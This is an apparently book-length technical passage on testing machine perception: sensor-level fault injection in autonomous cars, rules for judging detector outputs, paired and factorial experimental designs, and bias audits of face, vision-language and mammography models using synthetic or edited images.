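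A virtual object must also appear in the data from every sensor that would detect a real one. Many systems fuse their sensors, combining the data before deciding what is there. If the tester adds a pedestrian to the camera image but not to the lidar data, the lidar still measures the empty road behind the pedestrian. The system may then dismiss the figure as a reflection, and the tester records a miss that a real pedestrian would not have caused. The timing must match too. If one sensor's data are 100 milliseconds old, a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second will be half a metre out of place in them, and the system may treat the two detections as different objects. *CADSim* (2023) avoids mismatches in shape by producing the camera image and the lidar points from the same three-dimensional model of a car.

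Disagreement between sensors can also be a fair test. A life-size photograph of a person on the back of a bus looks like a pedestrian in camera data and a flat panel in lidar data. Fusion can also fail when each source works correctly. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2025) reports cases in which a car that shared sensor data with other cars and roadside equipment lost an object it had detected correctly on its own. Before counting such failures, a tester can insert an object that the system should detect easily. If the system misses that one too, the test rig is probably at fault.

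### Seventy-two disturbances on recordings and on the road

Each injection point leaves something out, so the same disturbance can give different results at different points. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) measured this in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* with 41 camera effects and 31 lidar effects, such as snow, blur, compression and missing points. They applied these effects to recordings, then on the computers of a Volkswagen Passat, and then to the live sensor data of the same car as it drove.

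The tests covered two driving systems. The first is a neural network that turns a camera image directly into a steering command. It was trained on 292,000 images recorded on 150 drives along the test street. The second uses lidar and has separate programs for perception, planning and control. Its perception program groups neighbouring lidar points into objects by a geometric rule rather than with a learned detector. The street is a 450 m public road with three curves, no lane markings, and parked cars that take up part of the lane. The tests were run on sections of it at 20 km/h.

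The researchers used recordings from a 128-second drive, with 3,840 images and 640 lidar scans. They compared each system's output on the altered data with its output on the original data, averaging the squared difference between the two steering commands for the camera system and counting how many of the original detections remained for the lidar system. The worst camera effect, snowflakes, produced an average squared difference of 2.66, which corresponds to about 93 degrees at the steering wheel. Most camera effects were much milder, and only eight exceeded 1.0. Nearly half of the lidar effects removed at most a tenth of the detections.

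The next stage was to check whether the effects were fast enough to use in traffic. The camera delivered 30 images a second and the lidar 5 scans, so the program had 33 milliseconds to alter an image and 200 to alter a scan. Five camera effects and 11 lidar effects took too long. Two detailed physical models of snow needed 22 and 36 seconds per scan. A simple snow model, related to the fog formula in the previous section, needed less than 2 milliseconds.

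On the road, each effect started at its highest severity, and the researchers reduced the severity only after a failure. At least 15 of the 36 remaining camera effects made the car fail, as did 16 of the 20 remaining lidar effects. Failures included steering too wildly to start, leaving the lane, and hitting an obstacle such as a parked car. The recordings gave little warning of which effects would do this:

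| Effect | Result on recordings | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes (camera) | Error 2.66 | Too unstable to start at four of five severities |
| Raindrops (camera) | Error 0.80 | Completed at the highest severity |
| JPEG compression (camera) | Error 0.35 | Steered too far at the three highest severities |
| Gaussian noise (camera) | Error 0.10 | Completed at the highest severity |
| High-pass filter, which keeps only fine detail (camera) | Error 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route at the highest severity |
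| Random loss of points (lidar) | 74% of detections remained | Completed at the highest severity |
| Impulse noise (lidar) | 96% of detections remained | Failed at all three severities |

Lambertenghi and colleagues also calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the effects in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.56 between the camera system's error on recordings and its failure rate on the road, and 0.40 between the lidar system's lost detections and its failures. None of the five worst camera cases by error was among the five worst by failure rate, but this is weak evidence. The 119 road tests covered about as many combinations of effect and severity, so the car drove most combinations only once. Many of them therefore tie at a failure rate of 100%, which makes a list of the worst five partly arbitrary. A single run also can't show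 whether the car would fail again.

### Why small errors could cause a crash

Averaging explains part of the contrast. The errors in the table are averages over five severities, and the car often failed only at the highest. Pixelation has an average error of 0.10 but reaches 0.39 at its worst severity, and it made the car steer off course at the highest setting. Averaging doesn't explain the result for the high-pass filter, whose error is about 0.10 at every severity.

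An average of squared errors also ignores their direction, so an error that always points to the left gets the same score on the recording as an equally large one that switches between left and right from one frame to the next. An error of 0.10 corresponds to about 18 degrees at the steering wheel. If 15 degrees at the steering wheel turn the front wheels by one degree, and the axles are 2.8 m apart, a constant error of 0.10 to the left will put a car at 20 km/h about a metre off its line after three seconds, while the car will stay close to its line if the error keeps switching sides.

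Errors can also build up on the road, because the test there is closed-loop. A car that has drifted a metre sees the street from an unfamiliar position, and a network trained on normal drives may steer even worse from there. In several failed runs, the car was further from its line before the failure than in successful runs with the same effect, which fits a gradual drift. The failures also clustered at a few places on the route, including a curve beside parked cars, where there was little room to recover.

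The lidar system seems to have failed for a different reason. During the drives, nearby cars briefly vanished from its object list and then returned. Such a gap barely lowers the detection rate, but at 20 km/h the car covers 1.1 m between two scans, and the planner may start to steer into an occupied space. The researchers note that the system still detected nearby vehicles in at least 94% of cases, but they calculated that figure only from successful runs, so it doesn't show how much the system missed before a collision.

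The effects were also useful for training. The researchers retrained the camera network on a mixture of original and altered images and drove both versions with mud on the windscreen, with raindrops, in low sun and on a wet road. The original network failed in 11 of 12 runs, and the retrained one completed all 12.

All these results come from one car on one street. The researchers inserted the effects without changing the driving software, but they had a test vehicle whose sensor messages they could intercept and forward. The buyer of an ordinary car lacks this access and would have to use a dummy.

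### Skipping perception altogether

The last injection point comes after the perception software. Instead of an image, the tester supplies the object list that perception would normally produce, with deliberate mistakes added. In Rong and colleagues' version, the simulator sends correct bounding boxes straight to the planner.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) tested which perception errors are most dangerous. A simulated car had to cross a street on which five other vehicles had the right of way. In 8,695 runs, the car's perception had only ordinary sensor error. In another 9,661, the researchers also enabled one of six faults, with a probability of 1% to 50%. Enabling a fault tripled the odds of a collision, which were about 1 in 100 without one. Missing vehicles multiplied the odds by 5.2, a blind region by 4.9, vehicles reported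 at the wrong angle by 2.5, nonexistent vehicles by 2.2, and a delay of 0.3 or 0.6 seconds by 1.8. Errors in the distance to the other vehicles had no clear effect on collisions, but they reduced the gap between the cars.

A test like this can't find a perception fault, because it runs no perception software. It can help a tester decide which faults to look for, and at this crossing a missed car was worse than an imaginary one. The reverse could easily be true on a motorway, where braking hard for an imaginary car may cause a rear-end crash. The planner in the study was also deliberately simple, and one that keeps a vehicle in memory for a second after it vanishes from the list would probably handle brief misses better.

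## Deciding whether an output is wrong

A tester who has the scene file for an image knows what the image shows, but still needs a rule for how far the output may differ from the truth before it counts as wrong. A tester who starts from an unlabelled photograph needs the same rule but also doesn't know the right answer. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. It is awkward for perception systems because one picture has many acceptable outputs. A bounding box one pixel too wide does no harm, and one service may return "person" where another returns "pedestrian", so the tester also has to decide which labels mean the same thing.

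### Comparing the output with a known answer

The usual measure for boxes is the overlap from the night street example, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This is called intersection over union (IoU). Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector returns a box of the same size 25 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 75 × 200 = 15,000 pixels and cover 125 × 200 = 25,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.60. The detection passes if the tester requires an IoU of at least 0.5, but fails if the minimum is 0.7.

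A fixed IoU threshold is stricter for distant objects because their boxes are smaller. When a box of width w is k pixels too far to one side, the IoU is (w − k)/(w + k). A detector whose boxes are always three pixels off scores 0.94 on the box above, but only 0.60 on the pedestrian 40 m away, whose box is 12 pixels wide. At a threshold of 0.7, it would appear to miss distant people.

Most pictures contain several objects, so the tester has to pair true boxes with returned boxes before scoring them. Each true box gets at most one returned box, which must have the same class and enough overlap. A true box without a partner is a missed detection, and a returned box without one is a spurious detection. A returned box whose overlap is just under the threshold therefore leads to both errors, even though the detector found the object.

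If a street has ten pedestrians and the detector returns 12 boxes, eight of which match a pedestrian, its recall is 8/10 and its precision is 8/12. Discarding boxes with low confidence usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision summarises this trade-off over all confidence cut-offs, and mean average precision (mAP) averages it over the object classes.

None of these scores measures how an error affects the car's driving. Suppose the car estimates a pedestrian's distance from the bottom edge of the box, on a flat road, with a camera 1.3 m above the ground. At 40 m, the pedestrian's feet appear 32.5 pixels below the horizon. If the bottom edge is five pixels too high, the car places the pedestrian at 47 m and may brake too late, yet the IoU is 0.89. In the night street example, the box that is five pixels too far left fails, although it misplaces the pedestrian by only 20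 cm.

Testers can allow for this by weighting errors according to their consequences. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, judged the detection of a stop sign by whether the car could still stop in time. They computed the stopping distance in metres as

s r / 3.6 + s² / (250 f),

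where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). If a detector first finds the sign at 40 m, the delay is harmless on the dry road and dangerous on the wet one.

Vassilev and colleagues require that the average confidence of five detectors in the sign reach 0.75 before the car comes within its stopping distance, and stay at or above that level. A later drop counts as a failure because the car might release the brakes. They used the dry-road stopping distance in all their simulated tests, including those with rain, so a pass in the rain doesn't show that the car could have stopped on a wet road.

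### Comparing two outputs of the same system

Metamorphic testing doesn't require a known correct output. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output follows a metamorphic relation, a rule for how it should change or stay the same. For example, *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) points out that a detector should find the same objects in a video whether it plays forwards or backwards. A relation can also require some parts of the output to change and others to stay the same. In an example from *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, by Hu, Salay and colleagues, when an object moves within the picture, its box should move by the same amount but keep its size and class, and no other detection should appear or vanish.

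MetaOD, the tool presented in *Metamorphic Object Insertion for Testing Object Detection Systems*, applies the idea to detectors that a tester can reach only through their inputs and outputs. It cuts objects out of pictures, selects one and inserts it into a background photograph. The detector then processes the photograph with and without the extra object. If D(x) is the set of detections in the original and D(x′) the set in the altered picture, the relation is

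D(x′) without the inserted object = D(x).

Suppose the photograph shows two parked cars and a cyclist, and the program adds a dog on the pavement. If the detector finds the cyclist only in the original, we know without labelling the photograph that one of its two answers must be wrong, because the cyclist is in both pictures.

MetaOD found tens of thousands of detection failures across four commercial detection services and four pretrained models from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Retraining a model on the pictures that had caused errors raised its mAP from 9.3 to 10.5 on a scale of 100, which suggests that at least some of the failures came from real weaknesses. The number of failures found is not a failure rate, because a program can always find more by making more pictures.

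Some violations of such a relation are false alarms. The dog may hide part of the cyclist, which makes missing the cyclist excusable. The picture may also look unnatural, and *Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction* objects that a failure on such a picture may not reflect the detector's ability. In other cases, the detector's confidence may hardly have changed. If a service discards detections below a confidence of 0.5, a cyclist whose score drops from 0.51 to 0.49 disappears from the list.

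Boxes also shift slightly between runs. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which deals with cars that share sensor data, reports that requiring identical detections can therefore produce many false alarms. A tester can avoid most of these by pairing the two sets of boxes with an IoU threshold and ignoring lost objects whose confidence was close to the cut-off. The tester still has to inspect a sample of the remaining violations by eye.

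Such a check can change the result considerably. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), three researchers checked 967 violations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of the false alarms was a problem with the altered input. That study tested text, so the percentage may not carry over to images, but people also rejected many of the pasted street scenes described earlier.

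MetaOD's relation also can't detect a consistent error. A detector that never returns any boxes satisfies it on every photograph. The V2X study adds a stricter relation, under which the system must detect an inserted object and stop reporting a deleted one. The tester knows the right answer for that object, having added or removed it. Errors about the rest of the scene can still go unnoticed if they are the same in both pictures. In the study of language models, tests with labelled data found more faults overall, but the metamorphic tests found some that those tests had missed.

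Even a genuine violation doesn't show which of the two outputs is wrong. Hu and colleagues ran the detector YOLOv4 on a street photograph and on a copy with added noise too faint for people to notice. In the noisy copy, the detector mistook a sign for a traffic light, but it also found a car it had missed in the original. Both changes violate the relation, although the second corrected an error.

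### Comparing several systems

A tester can also send one picture to several detectors and look for disagreement. If four of them find a stop sign and the fifth doesn't, at least one is wrong. Software engineers call the other programs in such a comparison pseudo-oracles. This method needs no labels, but the tester must have other systems that do the same job.

Vassilev and colleagues measured disagreement among five publicly available detectors. They simulated 972 approaches to a stop sign, varying the weather and the objects in the way, then 1,056 more under harsher conditions. For each picture, they set any confidence below 0.20 to zero and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five scores. Poor light, from fog or a low sun, affected the detectors most.

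If four detectors return 0.9 for a sign and a fifth returns nothing, the mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so a tester would notice the disagreement. If all five miss the sign, the standard deviation is zero, just as it is when all five return 0.9. In a simulation, the scene file shows that the sign is there, so a tester can tell from the low mean that the detectors failed. With unlabelled photographs, a tester who looks only for disagreement would overlook the failure.

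Shared misses would be rare if the detectors failed independently. Five detectors that each missed 10% of signs would all miss the same sign in 1 of 100,000 pictures. But if 3% of the pictures are so dark that every detector fails, all five miss the sign in at least 3,000 of the 100,000, and comparing their outputs reveals none of these misses. Vassilev and colleagues used detectors trained on the same collection of photographs, MS COCO, to make them easier to compare. This also makes shared errors more likely, because all five had few training examples of any kind of scene that is rare in the collection.

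Many errors affect only one system. In the experiment with pasted and recoloured objects described earlier, the 1,210 inconsistencies came from 884 pictures, so at least 558 of those pictures caused an inconsistency in only one of the five systems. Comparing the systems' outputs would probably have flagged most of these.

Disagreement can also count against the better system. If the product under test finds a pedestrian in deep shadow and the four detectors used for comparison don't, a majority vote will count its correct detection as a false one. Testers should therefore use disagreement to choose images for people to inspect, and those people should decide whether the output is wrong.

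### Counting only what people can still recognise

If a tester adds so much fog that nobody could find the pedestrian, a miss is weak evidence against the detector. One solution is to count failures only on pictures that people can still interpret. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) measured that limit for eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise and brightness.

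They needed a common scale, because the same setting can have opposite effects on different pictures. Brightening a dark photograph helps people recognise what is in it, while brightening a pale one makes it harder. They therefore used a published measure called visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information remains, and defined the visual change as

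Δ = 1 − VIF.

Δ is 0 if the picture is unchanged, or if the change is invisible or improves the picture. It approaches 1 as the picture becomes unrecognisable.

About 2,000 people took part online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose between "car" and "not car". A pattern of noise followed each picture to limit further processing in the brain. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each kind of change. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers then grouped the altered pictures by Δ and used a statistical test to find the value of Δ at which accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals.

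For frost, that point was 0.84, so a system's accuracy should not fall on frosted pictures with a Δ of up to 0.84. The limits depend on the photographs, so a tester can't simply copy them for a different camera. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures that look blurred to people, the limit was 0.61 for frost, and 0.60 instead of 0.94 for JPEG compression.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues checked met the standard, but the statistical rule was very demanding. A classifier passes only if D + 1.645σ is zero or less, where D is the estimated drop in accuracy from original to altered pictures and σ is the uncertainty of that estimate. A classifier that is equally accurate on both would pass only about 5% of the time. The accuracy of one classifier, ResNet50, fell from 99.53% to 99.08% with added noise, but that drop of 0.45 percentage points is smaller than its uncertainty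 of 0.61 points, so it may not be real. Another classifier's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast of the CIFAR-10 pictures changed, which is much stronger evidence of a weakness.

A larger study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), used 7,718 participants and 14 kinds of image damage. It found a wider gap between people and neural networks than earlier work had shown. Some kinds of damage affected people similarly, so testers could need fewer experiments.

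Human limits are a poor standard for some products. People can't say what a lidar should detect in a scan thinned by fog, because they have no comparable sense. Drivers also buy automatic braking partly to protect pedestrians they would overlook at night. Excluding every scene in which people fail would leave out some of the failures that matter most to these buyers, so it is better to report those scenes separately.

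### Inferring perception from behaviour

An ordinary car returns no bounding boxes, so the tester can observe only its braking and steering. Suppose a car slows from 50 to 30 km/h in fog as it approaches a dummy. It may have detected the dummy, or its software may reduce speed in any fog. The tester can repeat the run in the same fog without the dummy. If the car again slows to 30 km/h, the first run is not evidence that it detected the dummy.

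Unexplained braking is ambiguous. A car that slows beside a bus shelter may have mistaken a poster for a pedestrian, or it may slow at every bus stop as a precaution. The tester can cover the poster and drive past again. If the car no longer slows, the poster caused the braking, although the car may have classified it as an unknown obstacle rather than a person.

Late braking can come from late detection or from a planner that waits until braking is urgent, and a test at a single speed may not separate the two. Suppose one car first detects a dummy at 12 m and brakes at once. Another detects it much earlier but waits until 1.5 seconds before impact. Ignoring processing delays, they start to brake at these distances:

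| Speed | Late detection | Late decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 12 m | 12.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 20.8 m |

The two cars are almost impossible to tell apart at 30 km/h, but at 50 km/h the car with the patient planner starts braking almost 9 m earlier. A processing delay makes the difference larger, because the car that detects the dummy late travels further at the higher speed before it reacts.

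If a car doesn't brake at all, the tester can change the dummy's appearance but keep its path and speed the same. A change in the car's response suggests a fault in perception rather than planning, because a planner that receives only an object's class, position and speed gets no information about clothing. In the insurers' night tests, for example, the Mazda slowed for a dummy in black but not for one that also wore reflective strips.

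The opposite test keeps the object's appearance the same and changes how much danger it poses. A car that does not brake for a dummy on the pavement may have failed to detect it, or may have correctly classified it as no threat. If the car brakes from the same distance when the same dummy is in the lane, it can detect the dummy there, and it more likely detected the dummy in the first run too but did not brake because there was no threat. The background and viewing angle should stay as similar as possible, because they also affect detection.

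A dashboard display that draws the road users the car has detected can help locate a fault. If a pedestrian appears on the display and the car still doesn't brake, the planner is more likely to be at fault than the perception system, provided that the display and the brakes use the same detections.

Sometimes there is no clear boundary between perception and planning. A planner may brake only when the detector's confidence is high enough, so a low-confidence detection and a high threshold can together cause a failure to brake. Some driving systems, such as the camera network in the Volkswagen tests, turn images directly into steering commands without producing a list of objects.

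## Changing one factor at a time

Once a tester can tell which outputs are wrong, they can find out why. In the earlier example of the dark coat, the tester renders the scene again with a pale coat and changes nothing else. If the detector misses only the dark version, the dark coat caused the miss, provided that the detector always gives the same output for the same image.

Collected photographs rarely support such a conclusion, because skin tone, lighting, pose and clothing vary together in them. Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians at night and 4% by day, whatever their skin tone. If half the photographs of darker-skinned people were taken at night, but only a quarter of those of lighter-skinned people were, the detector misses 12% of darker-skinned people and 8% of lighter-skinned people. The whole 4-point gap comes from the lighting. A tester can remove the gap by comparing night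 with night and day with day, but only if someone has recorded the time of day. The same is true of every other factor that might matter.

### Counting pairs

Suppose a tester renders 1,000 pairs of street scenes, and the two images in each pair differ only in the pedestrian's skin tone. The detector gives these results:

| | Finds the darker version | Misses the darker version |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the lighter version | 810 | 60 |
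| Misses the lighter version | 30 | 100 |

It misses 160 of the darker versions and 130 of the lighter ones, a difference of 3 percentage points. Only the 90 pairs with different results contribute to this difference. With b = 60, c = 30 and n = 1,000, the calculation is:

difference = (b − c) / n = 0.030

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √89.1 / 1,000 = 0.0094

95% interval = 0.030 ± 1.96 × 0.0094 = 0.0115 to 0.0485

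The detector therefore misses the darker version between 1.15 and 4.85 percentage points more often. If skin tone made no difference, each of the 90 pairs would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur about 0.2% of the time.

Pairing makes the estimate more precise. If the tester had used 1,000 darker pedestrians and 1,000 lighter ones in unrelated scenes and found the same 160 and 130 misses, the interval would run from −0.1 to 6.1 points, which includes zero. In the paired test, a scene too dark for the detector causes a miss in both versions, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

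The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the tester places 20 digital pedestrians in 50 streets each, one oddly shaped figure can account for many of the misses, and the true uncertainty is larger than the calculated value. When a tester examines many factors, some will also appear to matter by chance. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025), which examined how facial attributes affect five detectors of computer-generated faces, corrected for 250 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, about 12 of 250 tests would look significant even if no attribute had any effect. The correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so 1% becomes 0.004% for each test.

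### Crossing factors

A pair of tests shows the effect of one factor in one set of circumstances, and the effect may differ elsewhere. In a factorial design, the tester combines every value of one factor with every value of the others. The insurers' night tests did this with clothing and street lighting. On the unlit road, the Honda didn't slow at all for a dummy in black or in white. At 10 lux, it slowed by 9% for black and 95% for white, a difference of 86 percentage points. A tester who had compared clothes only on the unlit road would have concluded that colour made no difference. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another.

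Full factorial designs grow quickly. Six factors with four values each make 4,096 combinations, and ten make more than a million.

### Response curves

For a factor such as distance or contrast, a tester can try many values and plot the detection rate against them. Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, draw the same kind of curve for human observers. It is often S-shaped, and a common formula for detection at distance d is

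p(d) = 1 / (1 + exp((d − m) / w)),

where m is the distance at which the detector finds half the pedestrians, and w sets how gradually its performance falls off. Suppose w is 5 m for everyone, but m is 60 m for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55 m for darker-skinned ones:

| Distance | Lighter detected | Darker detected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 99.97% | 99.91% | 0.1 |
| 40 m | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 |
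| 57.5 m | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 |
| 80 m | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.1 |

A tester who used only one distance would report no difference at 20 m and a very large one at 57.5 m, but both results come from the same 5 m shift between the curves. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 5 m in 0.36 seconds, so the darker-skinned pedestrian loses that much reaction time.

### The first audit with matched synthetic faces

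The best-known use of paired inputs grew out of a 2017 test of three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a portrait. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested the systems on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of photographs of parliamentarians from Scandinavia and Africa, and found far more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) asked whether skin tone itself caused the errors. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the photographs have short hair, so a system that relies on hair length could make the same errors.

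To separate the two factors, they used StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. They generated 5,000 random faces, had online workers rate them, and fitted a simple linear model for each attribute. Each model gives a direction in the space of numbers along which one attribute changes, such as hair length. Starting from a random face, they moved along three of these directions to make a set of eight faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. They made 1,000 of these sets.

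The directions overlap, so at first shorter hair also made faces look more masculine. Suppose h and q are unit vectors for hair length and female appearance, with h·q = 0.3. Each step along h also moves the face 0.3 of a step along q. Balakrishnan and colleagues subtracted the overlap, which for two attributes means replacing h with h − (h·q)q. Moving along the new direction leaves the model's estimate of gender unchanged, although the face may still change in ways that a linear model doesn't capture.

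They therefore also had people rate the finished faces. Five workers rated each of the 13,000 images on eight attributes, including how fake it looked, for a total of 520,000 ratings. This took about ten hours and cost roughly $6,200, at 1.2 cents a rating. The researchers used the gender that people perceived as ground truth, even where the generator had aimed for the other one. They discarded faces that looked fake or fell between categories, then those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 of the 8,000 matched faces.

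The researchers tested two gender classifiers that they had trained on public photographs. They avoided commercial systems, which can change without notice, so that other researchers could repeat the test. On the parliamentary photographs, both classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women, just as the commercial systems had. On the matched faces, skin tone had a negligible effect. The classifiers made more errors on women with short hair, and age, facial hair and makeup also affected accuracy. An engineer using the matched-face results would add short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone to the training data, rather than the dark-skinned women they would add based on the parliamentary photographs.

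The finding about skin tone is uncertain because the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. If the classifiers treat earrings as a sign of a woman, they would do unusually well on dark-skinned women, the group in dispute, and this could hide a real effect of skin tone. The researchers couldn't correct for this because nobody had rated the images for earrings. The generator also often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which may explain why long hair didn't increase errors on men.

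The matched faces help to find the cause of the errors, but even if hair length is the whole explanation, photographs that resemble the system's real users are still useful for showing who is affected. A woman misclassified because of her short hair is still misclassified, and if more women in one group wear their hair short, that group suffers more errors.

### Matched faces for recognition

Face recognition, which decides whether two pictures show the same person, is harder to audit with generated faces because they belong to no real person. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, had people judge whether two generated faces showed the same person. They made six versions of each of 100 random starting faces, one for each combination of two genders and three racial groups (White, Black and East Asian). They then varied each version's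 pose, lighting, age and expression separately. This gave 10,200 faces, which they combined into 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and gender.

Nine workers judged each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest scores and averaged the other five. They collected 555,000 annotations in total, including ratings of single faces.

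The researchers tested three publicly available research models, and all three made the fewest errors on White faces. One did much worse on Black women when the pose changed, and all three did worst on Black men when the apparent age changed. The generator models the head in three dimensions, so the researchers could turn it by exactly 15 or 30 degrees to either side. This produced a simple response curve, with similarity scores for the same person falling as the angle grew. Pose and expression affected the models more than age and lighting did.

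Race is harder to control than pose. Liang and colleagues used an existing classifier's labels for 100,000 generated faces to find the directions for race and gender. The 2020 study had generally avoided this method because a classifier's biases can affect the directions. Changing race also alters skin tone and facial shape together, so the results don't show which of these the models respond to.

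Annotators also disagreed with each other, with a typical spread in identity scores of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than the gap between neighbouring answers if the five answers are evenly spaced. Averaging reduces random disagreement, but it can't correct an error that most annotators share. People generally recognise faces from their own group better, and the researchers couldn't ensure that the annotators came from different parts of the world. If most of them were poor at telling East Asian faces apart, some of their mistakes would be counted as the models' errors, but the researchers found no such difference between groups in the annotations. Annotators might also have relied on hairstyles, which are often almost identical in faces made from the same starting point, but removing the hair gave similar results.

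Other researchers have reused these faces under the name CausalFace. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) used them to measure which social traits CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, associates with which faces. *GANDiff-FR* (Reaj, Fahad and colleagues, 2025) used a newer set of 10,000 faces and attributes 42% of the remaining bias in recognition models to lighting. Its results are less convincing because it reports gaps of 6.3, 3.8 and 2.5 points between the best- and worst-served groups for its three models, while its own table of results gives 4.4, 2.5 and 1.3.

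### Keeping everything else the same

Using more images doesn't make up for poor control over how they differ. Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) built more than 30 million images for *VIGNETTE*, each showing two people side by side, to test models that answer questions about pictures. They generated each person from a separate written prompt, which might describe someone of a particular identity cooking. The two people can therefore differ in clothes, pose and kitchen as well as identity, and any of these could affect the model's answer. The set covers far more identities and activities than the face audits, which makes it useful for finding patterns to test more carefully.

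Editing a real photograph keeps more of the picture constant. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to make ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people at work. They instructed it to vary the face across five racial groups and two genders and to leave the clothing, pose and background alone. The results matched both the intended race and the intended gender in 97.9% of the images. The researchers then showed five models every possible pair of faces from the same photograph and asked, for example, which person earned more or seemed safer to approach. The models tended to choose men for income and women for safety.

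The order of the pictures can also affect the result, since a model might prefer the first one it receives. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and kept a result only if the model chose the same person twice. They discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer. Refusal rates differed more between groups on the safety question than on the others, so discarding pairs may have affected that result. The 2,160 pairs per question came from only 48 original photographs, so the researchers estimated their uncertainty by resampling photographs instead of pairs.

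The edit itself may also cause the change in output. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested for this with a placebo, an edit of the same kind in a place that shouldn't matter. The study examined four models that score the visual quality of images. It made the skin in 210 real portraits lighter or darker in steps, up to 15 points in either direction on a 100-point lightness scale. LAION-Aesthetics, a widely used scorer, gave the unedited portrait close to its highest score and gave lower scores as the skin was edited in either direction. A tester who had only darkened the skin would have reported a bias against dark skin, and one who had only lightened it would have reported the opposite.

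Xu then applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. The scorer's penalty was statistically indistinguishable from the penalty for changing the skin, with a ratio of 0.81 between the two and a 95% interval from 0.54 to 1.19. The penalty therefore seems to come mainly from the editing, though the interval is wide enough to allow a modest effect of skin. A second scorer, PickScore, also gave the real portraits lower scores after edits in either direction, but the other two didn't show this pattern. LAION-Aesthetics appeared to score darker skin much higher on generated faces, but not on the real portraits.

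Some factors can't be changed alone. When Xu widened or narrowed people's bodies, the edit always distorted the image as well, and Xu concluded that this method can't measure body-type bias. Race is hard to isolate because it involves several features. Xu reports that Abdel Magid and colleagues rejected skin tone as a stand-in for race in a 2026 audit, partly because it leaves out features such as hair texture. Changing the whole face comes closer to what people mean by race than changing skin tone alone, but the tester then can't tell which feature caused the result.

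Adjusting the generator's directions, rating the images and correcting for the ratings by regression all work only for attributes that somebody has thought to record. Once someone notices the earrings, the tester can have them rated and remove their effect, but other such details may still go unnoticed. The correction also depends on the form of the regression. Balakrishnan and colleagues assumed that each attribute contributes separately to the error, although they found that age and gender interact.

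### Mammograms of simulated patients

A physics simulator lets the tester set a factor directly instead of looking for a direction that seems to control it. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have used one to test AI that looks for tumours in mammograms. With a simulator, they can measure the effect of radiation dose by repeating the same exposure, which a hospital can't do with a real patient because the extra radiation could harm her.

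Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, built 1,200 digital breasts, 300 in each of four classes of density, from fatty to dense. Density here means the share of glandular tissue, which can hide a tumour on an X-ray. They put a mass in half the breasts, compressed them as a mammography machine would, and simulated the X-rays passing through. They varied these factors:

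| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Breast density | Fatty, scattered, heterogeneously dense, dense |
| Radius of the mass | 5, 7 or 9 mm |
| Density of the mass, relative to glandular tissue | 1.0, 1.06 or 1.1 |
| Radiation dose, relative to the recommended dose | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% |

The 9 mm masses don't fit in the two densest classes, so the design has 150 combinations instead of 180. Each combination has 300 images, for a total of about 45,000 in the set, which is called M-SYNTH. Producing it took about two weeks on a computer cluster.

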